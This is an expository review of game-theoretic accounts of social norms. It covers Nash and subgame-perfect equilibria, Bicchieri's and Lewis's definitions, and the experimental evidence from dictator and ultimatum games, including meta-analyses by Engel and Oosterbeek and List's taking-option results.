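# Game-theoretic equilibria and social norms: the evidence from dictator, ultimatum and public goods games

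## Equilibrium, norms and what theory predicts in the three games

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends partly on what others do. Since the 1960s philosophers and economists have used it to explain social norms, the informal rules about sharing, cooperating or returning favours that people in a group follow without a law requiring it. On their account, a norm lasts because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Game theorists call such a pattern of behaviour an equilibrium. For about four decades experimenters have compared the theory's predictions with what people do when they play the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games for real money. People often depart from the simplest predictions, but whether that counts against the equilibrium account of norms depends on what the account claims and what the experiments test.

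### The vocabulary of games

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, defines a strategy as a function that assigns an action to every situation in which the player might have to choose. "Accept any offer of three dollars or more and refuse the rest" is therefore one strategy, even for a player who receives only one offer.

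A payoff can be measured in money or in utility, and much of the later dispute depends on the difference. Money is what the experimenter pays out. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much a player prefers them, for whatever reason. Someone who would rather get nothing than accept two dollars from a stranger who keeps eight loses money by refusing but gains utility. *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) represents the material payoff as only one term in a player's utility.

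A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In Lahno's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is dominant for both players because it gives a player 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

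Most games have no dominant strategy, so the theory relies on weaker concepts for them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the left. A game can therefore have several Nash equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one will be played.

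Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose a shopkeeper threatens to burn her own stock if a rival opens next door, and the rival stays away. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither would gain by changing only their own strategy. But if the rival did open, the shopkeeper would only hurt herself by burning the stock. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain a Nash equilibrium from every later point in the game, which rules out the shopkeeper's threat.

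An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common in a population, cannot be displaced by a small number of users of another strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts how the economist Robert Sugden analysed conventions in these terms, using property as his example. Two people want the same object, and a fight would harm each of them more than a half share would benefit them. If nearly everyone fights for what they already hold and gives way over what somebody else holds, a newcomer who always fights gets into damaging fights, and a newcomer who always gives way loses things he could have kept. People in such a population don't need to reason about the game, as long as they copy or inherit whatever has done well.

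### Norms and conventions

"Norm" has many meanings in the social sciences, and some of them would make the equilibrium account true by definition. If a norm were any regular behaviour, brushing one's teeth in the morning would be one. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives a narrower definition, which has become a common reference point. It concerns rules of behaviour for situations in which people's interests conflict but all could gain from cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to those situations, and prefer to follow it if they believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it (normative expectations). Some people must also believe that others may punish or reward them, while for others the expectation is enough because they regard it as legitimate.

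Two consequences matter for interpreting experiments. First, the preference is conditional. A person who shares because sharing is the norm will stop if she learns that nobody else shares, whereas a pure altruist will continue. Bicchieri uses the same condition to distinguish social from moral norms in a later chapter, *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014). "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse, but nobody accepts the same excuse for murder. Second, a norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. They did this because they all knew the norm of returning favours. An experimenter who counted only acts of giving would have missed the norm.

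People have a self-interested reason to follow the same conventions as others, such as a dress code or a sign language, because they want to fit in or be understood. With a norm of cooperation, expecting everyone else to cooperate can just as easily tempt a person to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a convention as maintaining continuity between the individual's interests and the community's, whereas a social norm usually has to reconcile the two.

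### The equilibrium account in its strongest form

The modern account of conventions goes back to David Lewis, who published *Convention* in 1969. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions in more than one way and mainly want to match. On his definition, a regularity in how members of a population behave in a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold:

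1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is some incompatible alternative regularity, and everyone would prefer general conformity to that one if at least all but one conformed to it.

All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions. The fourth clause makes a convention more than a Nash equilibrium, because I lose if I depart from it and also want you to conform. The fifth captures the sense in which conventions are arbitrary.

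Edna Ullmann-Margalit extended the approach from conventions to norms in general. In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977) she argued that certain types of norm are possible solutions to problems built into the structure of three kinds of situation, namely those like the Prisoner's Dilemma, coordination situations, and situations of inequality. The philosopher Adrian Piper (1988), in a *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms*, gives honour, driving and private property as examples of these norms. Piper also said she was not sure she had stated the main thesis accurately, since in some places the book seems to claim only a correlation. Her doubt is fair, because the claim that a norm would solve a problem is much weaker than the claim that it exists because it solves the problem.

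Lahno's thesis is that any norm that is effective, or could become effective, corresponds to an equilibrium of the game that represents the situation. If a pattern of behaviour were not an equilibrium, somebody would do better by departing from it while the others kept to it. That person would depart, others in the same position would follow, and the pattern would collapse. When a game has several equilibria, a norm selects one by letting people know which to expect.

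The thesis has several strengths. It explains how order can persist with no authority to enforce it, and why societies differ, since groups facing the same problem can settle on different equilibria. It also explains why norms that serve people badly, such as duelling, survive, which is hard to do with theories that explain norms by their benefits. A man who thinks duels are idiotic may still be worse off if he is the only one to refuse. The thesis is also modest. It holds that an effective norm must be an equilibrium, but many equilibria will never become norms, and it does not explain how a population arrives at one equilibrium rather than another.

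Cooperation is the hard case for the view that norms are equilibria. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection, which requires no norm. A norm of cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium of the game as it stands, so defenders of the view have to say that people are playing a different game. Bicchieri holds that the norm changes people's preferences, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game with cooperation as one of its equilibria. Lahno and many economists point out that people who meet repeatedly are playing a repeated game, in which cooperative equilibria are possible. Either reply may be right, but under both, whether cooperation is an equilibrium depends on which game people are playing, and the experiments have to be interpreted with that in mind.

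### Three games and their money-maximising predictions

The benchmark for each game is the money-maximising prediction, which is the equilibrium if each player cares only about their own money and expects the same of others.

In the dictator game one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money, say ten dollars, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no move. The dictator gets nothing back for giving, so a dictator who maximises their own money gives nothing.

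The ultimatum game adds one move. A proposer suggests how to divide the ten dollars, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposal gives them, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. To find the subgame-perfect equilibrium one starts at the end. A responder who faces an offer of one dollar chooses between one dollar and zero, so she takes the dollar, and she would likewise take any larger amount. The proposer foresees this and offers the smallest unit, one dollar, keeping nine. (An offer of zero leaves the responder indifferent, so there is a second such equilibrium, in which she accepts even that. The difference amounts to a single unit.)

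Every other split is a Nash equilibrium too. Suppose the responder's strategy is to accept five dollars or more and refuse anything less. The proposer then does best to offer exactly five, because a higher offer wastes money and a lower one earns him nothing. The responder, offered five, does best to take it. The same construction works for any other amount. Subgame perfection rules out the equal split because carrying out the threat to refuse four dollars would cost the responder four dollars. So an even division does not by itself contradict Nash equilibrium, even among people who care only about money, but refusing a positive offer that has actually been made does. A money-maximiser always does better to accept such an offer, so the refusal occurs in no Nash equilibrium of the money game.

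In the public goods game the members of a group each decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all of them, givers or not. Take four players with 20 tokens each, and let every token in the pot pay 0.4 tokens to each of the four. This figure, what each member receives from one unit contributed, is the marginal per capita return. A player who contributes *c* tokens earns

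20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

Each token contributed to the pot produces 1.6 tokens for the group, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. Each player then earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player gets back only 0.4 of each token they contribute, and so loses 0.6.

| One player's choice | The other three give all 20 | The other three give nothing |
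|---|---|---|
| Gives all 20 | earns 32 | earns 8 |
| Gives nothing | earns 44 | earns 20 |

Giving nothing is better by 12 tokens in both columns, and by the same amount if the others' contributions fall anywhere in between. It is therefore a dominant strategy, and the prediction is that nobody contributes. The game is a four-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same structure appears whenever each token contributed returns less than 1 token to the giver but more than 1 in total to the group. If the experimenter repeats the game for an announced number of rounds, the prediction is still zero in every round, because nobody has a reason to give in the last round, so nobody has a reason to give in the one before, and so on back to the first.

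### What an experiment tests

To derive these predictions one needs more than the idea of equilibrium. An experiment tests four assumptions together:

- (a) The players are in equilibrium, each doing the best they can given what the others do.
- (b) They care only about their own money.
- (c) They expect the others to care only about money as well.
- (d) They treat the laboratory game as the whole game, with nothing before it, after it or around it.

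If the prediction fails, at least one of the four assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. A proposer who offers half may have misjudged what the responder would accept, which violates (a). He may like fairness, which violates (b). He may be entirely selfish but fear that the responder would reject a low offer out of pride, which violates (c). Or he may be following a habit from everyday life, where other people hear about stinginess, which violates (d).

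The economist Jörgen Weibull disputes the common claim that laboratory subjects violate Nash equilibrium: "few experiments actually provide evidence for this" (quoted in Siegfried 2006, *A Beautiful Math*). The early experiments assumed that subjects wanted as much money as possible, and the results may show only that this assumption was wrong. Colin Camerer, an economist who worked with anthropologists on games in small societies, told Siegfried that game theorists had imagined players who read the rules and solve a logic problem, while the actual players asked themselves what the game resembled in their own lives. When an experimenter explained a public goods game to her Kenyan assistants, they told her at once that it was just like *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for community projects.

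Weibull's point is sound, but it explains little if nothing limits its use. A theorist can reconcile any result with equilibrium by assuming that people preferred what they did. Lahno concedes something close to this when he notes that how far rationality constrains norms depends on what the theorist includes in a player's utility. Such an explanation is informative only if there is also evidence elsewhere for the preferences or expectations it relies on. Bicchieri accepts this requirement for her own account, which predicts in advance how people's behaviour should change if their beliefs about others change.

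Comparing the games also helps identify which assumption fails, because they don't all rely on the same ones. Assumption (c), about how greedy players expect others to be, doesn't matter for a dictator, because nobody can respond to him. Nor does it matter for a responder, who already has an offer in front of her, or for a contributor in a public goods game played once, who earns most by giving nothing whatever the others do. But a proposer has to guess how the responder will react, and a player in the early rounds of a repeated public goods game may have to guess whether giving now will encourage others to give later. If proposers offer much more than dictators give, fear of refusal is a plausible explanation.

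### Explaining a norm and justifying it

The discussion so far has been about explaining why a norm exists or persists. Whether there is good reason to follow or adopt the norm is a separate question, one of justification. People easily confuse the two. Bicchieri (2014) describes an ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be, and holds that many of the rights and duties people feel strongly about rest on nothing deeper than long habit.

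Showing that a norm is an equilibrium does little to justify it. In one of Lahno's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the wrestling and she prefers the cinema. The rule "do what the man prefers" solves their problem, and neither gains by breaking it alone. The rule "do what the woman prefers" would work equally well, so stability is no reason to choose one over the other. Bicchieri (2006) also describes norms that most followers privately dislike, while each assumes that the others sincerely support them.

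Lewis argued that an equilibrium can give rise to an obligation. Once a convention is in place, others expect and prefer me to conform, and conforming also serves my own preferences. Other things being equal, one ought to do what serves both other people's preferences and one's own, so I ought to conform. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows at most that conventions tend to acquire normative force, since rational agents could follow a convention without regarding it as a norm. The argument also requires my interests and other people's to align, as they do on the road. In a cooperation dilemma they conflict, and that is where social norms are most needed. Even on the road, the argument gives me a reason to drive on the side others use, but no reason for choosing that side in the first place.

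Designers of artificial agents need answers to both questions. A rule that each agent gains by breaking is unlikely to last among agents built to pursue their own payoffs. But a rule that lasts may still be unfair or wasteful, and its stability is no reason to choose it over another stable rule.

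## Dictator games: giving when the other side cannot object

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to choose between two ways of dividing $20 with another student: $10 each, or $18 for themselves and $2 for the other. Three-quarters chose the even split. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, calls this the first dictator game in economics and describes the choice as hypothetical. In 1994 Robert Forsythe and colleagues ran the game with real money and a finer range of amounts. They wanted to understand offers in the ultimatum game, where a proposer may be generous out of kindness or only from fear of a refusal. The dictator game removes that fear because the recipient cannot refuse. Forsythe's dictators gave away about 20% of the money on average. Many later experiments found similar results, with more than 60% of dictators usually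 giving something.

The mean gift calculated from the 1986 figures is 40%, twice what Forsythe's dictators gave. Hypothetical money may explain some of the gap, but the limited choices may also have affected the results, since the students could not keep the whole $20 or give $5.

### How much dictators give

*Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Engel, 2011) pooled 616 treatments, or sets of experimental conditions. Dictators gave away 28.35% of the money on average, but their choices varied widely. Of the dictators, 36.11% gave nothing, 16.74% split the money equally, 5.44% gave all of it away, and the remaining two-fifths or so chose some other amount.

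Engel also reports a lower average, 20.4%, from a fixed-effects model. This model assumes that every treatment measures the same underlying mean, and that results differ only by chance, depending on who took part. On that assumption, the best estimate gives more precise treatments more weight, equal to one divided by the square of the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a treatment's average. Suppose one treatment finds a mean gift of 10% with a standard error of 1 point, and another finds 40% with a standard error of 3 points. The first gets nine times the weight of the second, so the combined estimate is 13%, compared with a simple average of 25%.

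Engel's fixed-effects estimate is lower than 28.35% because giving tended to be lower in treatments with small standard errors. This may be partly because gifts vary little when nearly everyone gives close to nothing, and less variation produces a smaller standard error.

The rate of giving depends on who plays and under what conditions, so the assumption behind the 20.4%, that all the experiments measured the same rate, is false. Engel estimated that real differences between studies account for 97.1% of the variance in the results and sampling error for the other 2.9%. If the experiments had all measured the same rate, the share due to real differences would have been close to zero.

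The weights were also wrong. In the supplementary material to their paper *Incentivization matters*, Grech, Nax and Soos checked Engel's standard errors against the original studies and found many mistakes. Most often he had entered the standard deviation of individual gifts instead of the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of dictators. In a treatment with 100 dictators, this makes the standard error ten times too large and the weight a hundred times too small. The 20.4% is therefore not very reliable. The 97.1% is safer, because the corrected standard errors are mostly smaller. Chance then explains even less of the variation, so the true share is probably higher.

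Grech and colleagues then used the corrected data to estimate how each feature of a treatment changes the share given when the other features stay the same. Some of their estimates are large:

| Feature of the treatment | Change in the share given, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dictator earned the money | −17.3 |
| Recipient earned the money | +13.3 |
| Recipient is in need | +12.7 |
| Dictators are students | −11.8 |
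| Dictators are elderly, compared with student age | +32.0 |
| Dictator's identity is public | +5.7 |
| Dictator may take as well as give | −6.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Double-blind procedure | +0.3 (not statistically significant) |

These features and the others in the model account for a little over half of the variation between treatments. Living in a developing country or a small-scale society made almost no difference once the model controlled for the other features. Since students give less than other people, experiments that recruit only students probably understate how much a wider population would give.

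### A game with one player

Strictly speaking, the dictator game is not a game, because only the dictator makes a choice, so he does not have to predict what anybody else will do. The equilibrium is therefore whatever split he likes best. He gives nothing if he cares only about money, but gives $3 if he would rather the recipient have it than keep it himself.

An experiment tests four assumptions together, but a gift in the dictator game bears mainly on (b), that people care only about their own money. Assumption (a), that players are in equilibrium, requires only that the dictator choose what he prefers, and assumption (c), about how greedy others are, is irrelevant. Assumption (d) still matters, because a dictator who worries about his reputation outside the laboratory may give for selfish reasons.

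At face value, Engel's figures are evidence against selfishness but not against the equilibrium account of norms. They don't support that account either, because the standard dictator game doesn't measure or vary the expectations about other people that Bicchieri's definition of a norm depends on.

### Dictators who can take

If a gift of $2 reveals how much a dictator cares about the recipient, the gift should not depend on options he doesn't use. List tested this with students at the University of Maryland in 2005. In the baseline, everyone received $5, and each dictator received another $5, any part of which he could give to the recipient in steps of 50 cents. In a second treatment the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in a third he could take up to $5. A fourth treatment kept that option but made everyone work for the money first. Dictators earned $10 and recipients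 $5 for sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

| Treatment | Dictators | Share who gave something | Median gift | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only (baseline) | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| May take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0 | $0.33 |
| May take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |
| May take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | $0 | −$1.00 |

The fall in giving when dictators could take a single dollar is the most informative result. A dictator who gives $1 when he could have kept everything has already turned down a more selfish choice, so under the usual models of social preferences, such as inequality aversion, he should not switch to a still more selfish one. Only people who had been giving nothing should start to take, and the share of givers should stay near 71%, but it halved. The baseline group was small, but it behaved like those in earlier dictator games, and the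 fall was statistically significant.

Nicholas Bardsley found a similar pattern before List and published it in 2008 as *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two, and the option of taking made them less willing to give.

The money-maximising prediction still fails in the treatment with earned money. A dictator who cared only about his own money would have taken the full $5, but only 13 of 47 took anything. Three gave, and the other 31 neither gave nor took. List suggests that people have moral reservations about acting selfishly but will do so if the gain is large enough. When dictators could take up to $5, nearly twice as many took the full amount as when the limit was $1.

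The pooled evidence is less clear. Engel found no significant effect of allowing dictators to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, traced this to how he had coded the option. Their replication confirmed his other results but found a substantial, statistically significant fall in giving when dictators could take. Grech and colleagues also estimate a fall, but it could be due to chance. The experiments deserve more weight than the regressions because List varied the options among students from one university, while the regressions compare treatments that differ in many ways at once.

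### Audience, effort and payment

Some dictators may give because somebody is watching. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) introduced a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenter could not know what each dictator gave, and many more dictators kept everything. In a second study (1996), giving fell as anonymity increased. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) made selfishness harder to detect by sometimes letting chance override the dictator and leave the recipient with nothing. The more likely an override was, the more dictators gave nothing and the fewer split equally, presumably because a recipient who got nothing could not tell whether to blame the dictator.

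However, the estimated effect of double-blind procedures across all of Engel's treatments is close to zero. Hiding the size of the gift from the recipient seems to matter more. Dictators who could choose to hide it gave about 8 percentage points less. An audience doesn't always make people more generous, either. Martin Dufwenberg and Astri Muren (2006) found that dictators gave less when they were paid in public than in private. Concern for appearances explains part of the giving, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it.

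Giving also depends on where the money came from. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) made the dictator's sum depend on his score in a test, and dictators gave less than they did from a windfall. When Robert Oxoby and John Spraggon (2008) had the recipient earn the money, dictators sometimes gave away more than half. Both results match the large estimates for earned money in the pooled data. In an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues (2013), however, the origin of the money had no significant effect, and a taking option reduced what recipients got whether or not the money was earned.

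Experimenters also differ in which decisions they pay subjects for, and until recently few treated this as important. In the standard protocol, half the subjects are dictators and the rest are passive. In a protocol with role uncertainty, everyone decides as a dictator, and the experimenter picks at random whose decisions count. In an interactive protocol, everyone gives to one person and receives from another, so each subject earns two payments.

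The interactive protocol turns the dictator's decision into a proper game. Someone who wants to end up with about as much as everyone else now has to guess how much she will receive before deciding how much to give. A subject who cares only about her own money still gives nothing, but anyone else's best choice can depend on what others do. Grech and colleagues' estimates imply that subjects give about 5 percentage points less in interactive games than in standard ones when the recipient gets one dollar for each dollar given, but about 3 points more when the experimenter doubles every gift. A researcher who compares one group in the interactive version with another in the standard version could easily mistake the effect of the protocol for a difference between the people in the two groups.

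### Measuring the norm

List suggests that changing the menu changes which norm people think applies. He calls this explanation speculative, and on his evidence alone it is. It explains nothing if "the norm changed" means only that behaviour changed. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, avoided this problem by measuring the norm separately, among people who never played the game.

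The experimenters described a dictator's choices to 199 subjects, who rated each choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". After the session they picked one choice at random. Anyone whose rating of that choice matched the most common rating in the session earned an extra $5 or $10, depending on the city. A rater therefore does best to predict what the others will say rather than report her own opinion.

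The rating task is a coordination game with many equilibria. If everyone ticked "very appropriate" for everything, nobody would gain by answering differently. The payments don't favour one equilibrium over another, so raters need some shared knowledge to settle on an answer. Krupka and Weber rely on the norm for this. They left out a "neutral" category because raters might have matched on it simply because it was in the middle.

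Krupka and Weber compared two versions of the dictator game with identical outcomes. In the standard version the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the "bully" version both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. A dictator can thus end up with $8 by giving $2 or by taking $3. Scoring the ratings from −1 to 1 gives these averages:

| Dictator's and recipient's final money | Standard version | Bully version |
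|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9 and $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8 and $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7 and $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6 and $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters judged the equal split appropriate in both versions, but judged every unequal split in the dictator's favour more harshly when it involved taking. The difference is smallest in the top row of the table, where the dictator ends up with everything.

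To get from ratings to predictions, Krupka and Weber write the utility of an action *a* as

*u*(*a*) = *V*(*π*(*a*)) + *γN*(*a*),

where *π*(*a*) is the money the dictator ends up with, *V* is how much he values it, *N*(*a*) is the rating, and *γ* is how much he cares about doing what others regard as appropriate. Take a dictator who values each dollar at 1 and has a *γ* of 2.9. In the standard version, keeping $10 gives him 10 − 2.9 × 0.80 = 7.68, and an equal split gives him 5 + 2.9 × 0.87 = 7.52, so he keeps everything. In the bully version the same calculation gives 7.39 for taking everything and 7.70 for the equal split, so he leaves the money as it is. His preferences have not changed, and neither has the money at stake.

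The ratings predict that more people will choose the equal split in the bully version, and that a larger share of the others will take everything, because taking a moderate amount already loses most of the approval. Krupka and Weber tested these predictions on a separate group of students, who knew nothing of the ratings and played for real money. They report that the ratings predict how behaviour changes between the versions and account for much of the variation across earlier dictator experiments, including List's. People behaved as if they would give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than something inappropriate, and this amount was stable across the experiments. The stability matters because a theory that allowed a different amount for each experiment could fit almost any result.

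Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in a paper also called *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, gave the rating task to dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found the same norms in all three groups. Dictators did not rate greed as more acceptable than recipients did. The method measures something narrower than a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. It captures what people jointly regard as appropriate, but it doesn't test whether they would stop complying if they learned that nobody else complied. And since raters earn money for matching each other, their answers are not evidence that the norm is a good one.

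### Artefact or norm?

Bardsley's title asks whether dictator giving is altruism or an artefact of the experiment. The case for an artefact starts with the setting, in which somebody in authority hands a student money and asks whether she would like to share it with a person who got less. If she can only give, keeping everything is her meanest option, and a small gift lets her avoid it. If she can also take money from the other person, keeping what she has looks moderate. List points out that people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers outside the laboratory, although students in many countries do so inside it.

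The rival view is that norms outside the laboratory also depend on context, so shifts in giving between dictator games do not show that giving is an artefact of the experiment. Krupka and Weber compare these shifts with tipping, which people may do at a coffee shop but not at a fast-food restaurant.

These two views are similar, since a student who works out what an unfamiliar situation calls for is doing what people do whenever they follow a norm. They differ over whose expectations she responds to. If she only wants to please the experimenter, giving should collapse when the experimenter can't see it. Hoffman's experiments partly fit that prediction, but the pooled data don't. The ratings alone aren't enough to decide between the two views, because raters might also have guessed what the experimenter considered proper. But the main patterns are familiar from ordinary life, where taking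 someone's money is worse than failing to give them some, and where people have a stronger claim to what they worked for. A norm that depends on context explains these patterns better than a wish to please the experimenter.

If that is right, no figure from a dictator game, whether 20% or 28%, measures how generous people are in general. Comparisons between games are safer. A proposer in an ultimatum game and a dictator with the same $10 have the same options, so the options cannot explain a difference between their offers. The difference can be explained by the recipient's power to refuse, either because proposers fear a refusal or because people think it proper to offer more to someone who has a say.

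## Ultimatum games: turning down money to refuse an unequal split

If both players in the ultimatum game cared only about maximising their own money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it. This has rarely happened in more than forty years of experiments. Proposers typically offer about 40% of the money, and responders refuse about one offer in six.

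### The first experiments

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the first of these experiments, which was run with economics students in Cologne. Each of 21 anonymous pairs had between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. Proposers offered 37% on average, and the most common offer, made by seven of them, was an equal split. Responders refused two offers, including one of 1.20 marks out of 4.

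The students played again a week later. According to economist Armin Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer fell to 32%, only two proposers offered an equal split, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. With a week to think, proposers made offers closer to the money-maximising prediction, although responders departed from it more than before.

Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared ultimatum games in four countries in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*. Such comparisons are difficult because the experimenter, the currency and the translation of the instructions all change with the country. To check whether these differences mattered, the researchers also ran a market game in each city. Nine buyers bid for an object worth the same to each of them and nothing to the seller, who could accept or refuse the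 highest bid. A buyer who bids low loses to anyone who bids slightly more, so in equilibrium the seller gets almost everything. Both games lasted ten rounds, and in the ultimatum game each player met a new partner every round.

Market prices converged to the equilibrium in all four cities, but ultimatum results did not match the prediction in any. Offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia, lower in Japan and lowest in Israel. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) lists an average offer of 44% and a rejection rate of 27% for Yugoslavia. Roth and colleagues argued that language, currency and experimenters could not explain the differences in bargaining, because the market results did not differ between countries.

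The market game also shows that people will reach a very unequal equilibrium in some settings. A buyer can't stop the seller from taking everything, because another buyer will make the deal, whereas a responder can always block an unequal split by refusing it.

Refusals were no more frequent in the countries with lower offers. If only the proposers had differed, with Israelis tougher than Americans, Israeli responders should have refused more often. Roth and colleagues concluded that people in different countries had different ideas of a reasonable offer. This fits the view of norms as equilibria, since the ultimatum game has many Nash equilibria and different populations may have settled on different ones. But the study covered only four cities, and when Nancy Buchan and colleagues (1999) compared students in Pennsylvania and Tokyo, they found higher offers in Japan, the reverse of the earlier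 result.

### Seventy-five results from 25 countries

Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled 75 results from 37 papers to see whether differences between countries were systematic. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Average offers in individual experiments ranged from 26% to 58%, and refusal rates ranged from zero to 40%. More than a third of the results came from the United States, and nearly two-thirds came from experiments whose participants were mainly economics or business students.

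There were too few results to compare individual countries, so the countries were grouped into eight regions. Offers did not differ significantly between regions, but refusals did. For offers of the same size, the refusal rate in Asia was about 13 percentage points higher than in the eastern United States, although this difference was only marginally significant. The rate in the western United States was 7 points lower than in the east. A gap that large within one country makes it hard to attribute the Asian figure to a shared culture. The Asian region also combined Mongolia, where responders refused 5% of offers on average, with Papua New Guinea, where they refused about 34%.

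They then tested whether behaviour varied with seven characteristics of each country: individualism, acceptance of unequal power, respect for authority, trust in other people, approval of competition, income per head and income inequality. None was significantly related to refusals. Only respect for authority was significantly related to offers, which were lower where people respected authority more.

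That is weak evidence of a cultural effect. Seven characteristics and two outcomes make fourteen tests, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result significant at the 5% level about half the time. The data on authority also covered only 13 of the 25 countries. Peru had the highest score for respect for authority and the lowest average offer, but the score came from a national survey and the offer from 21 Machiguenga men in the Amazon. National averages may be a poor guide to what a particular group considers fair, especially when most of the groups are students. Experiments in small-scale societies test the effect of culture across much more varied ways of life.

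Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, tried to change the cultural outlook of 240 Chinese students, whom they assigned at random to three groups. One group read a story and circled words such as "we" and "us", then imagined a team playing in a tennis final. The individualist group circled "I" and "me" and imagined a single player, and a control group read unrelated texts. Ultimatum offers were almost the same in all three groups, but the individualist group accepted fewer offers than the other two.

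In this experiment, as in the pooled results, responders' behaviour varied more than proposers'. But students given the collectivist texts accepted more offers than those given the individualist ones, which makes collectivism an unlikely explanation for the high refusal rate in Asia. Jiao and Zhao's basic comparison also treats ten decisions by one student as if ten different students had made them, which overstates the amount of independent evidence and makes the experiment look more precise than it is.

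### What each player's choice reveals

Unlike a generous offer, a refusal directly contradicts the prediction that players maximise their own money, because the responder gives up money she could have had.

A selfish proposer may still make a generous offer, because he has to consider whether the responder will accept it. Suppose responders refuse an offer of 20% half the time. The proposer keeps 80% when they accept and gets nothing when they refuse, so he earns 40% of the money on average. If responders always accept an equal split, he earns 50% by offering one, so he does better by offering half even if he doesn't care about fairness.

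More generally, if responders accept an offer of *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the proposer earns (1 − *x*) × *p*(*x*) on average, as a share of the total. An unequal offer pays better than a certain 50% only if *p*(*x*) is greater than 0.5/(1 − *x*):

| Offer | Proposer's share if the responder accepts | Acceptance rate needed to match an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 56% |
| 20% | 80% | 63% |
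| 30% | 70% | 71% |
| 40% | 60% | 83% |

In most experiments an offer of 20% would fail this test. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20% or less. An offer of 40% is more promising, because it earns the proposer more on average than an equal split if more than five in six responders accept it. This may be one reason the average offer is somewhat below half. Proposers who dislike risk have a further reason to be generous, since responders are more likely to accept a higher offer.

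So the typical offer may violate only the assumption that players expect others to care about nothing but money. A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be refused can still maximize his own earnings by making the typical offer. Refusals can also be part of an equilibrium if responders care about something besides money. Some responders may refuse anything below 40% while others would take 10%, and the proposer doesn't know which kind he faces. His best offer may then be one that some responders refuse.

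Comparing proposers with dictators gives a rough idea of how much of an offer is due to the threat of refusal. *Social preferences across different populations* combines 96 ultimatum results with 144 dictator results. To make the two games comparable, it includes only experiments with real money, anonymous players and at least eight possible offers, and leaves out those in which players earned their role. It estimates average offers of 42.6% in the ultimatum game and average gifts of 30.6% in the dictator game. On these figures, the threat of refusal adds about 12 percentage points, and proposers would give the rest anyway. The simple averages, 41.5% and 25.3%, differ by about 16 points.

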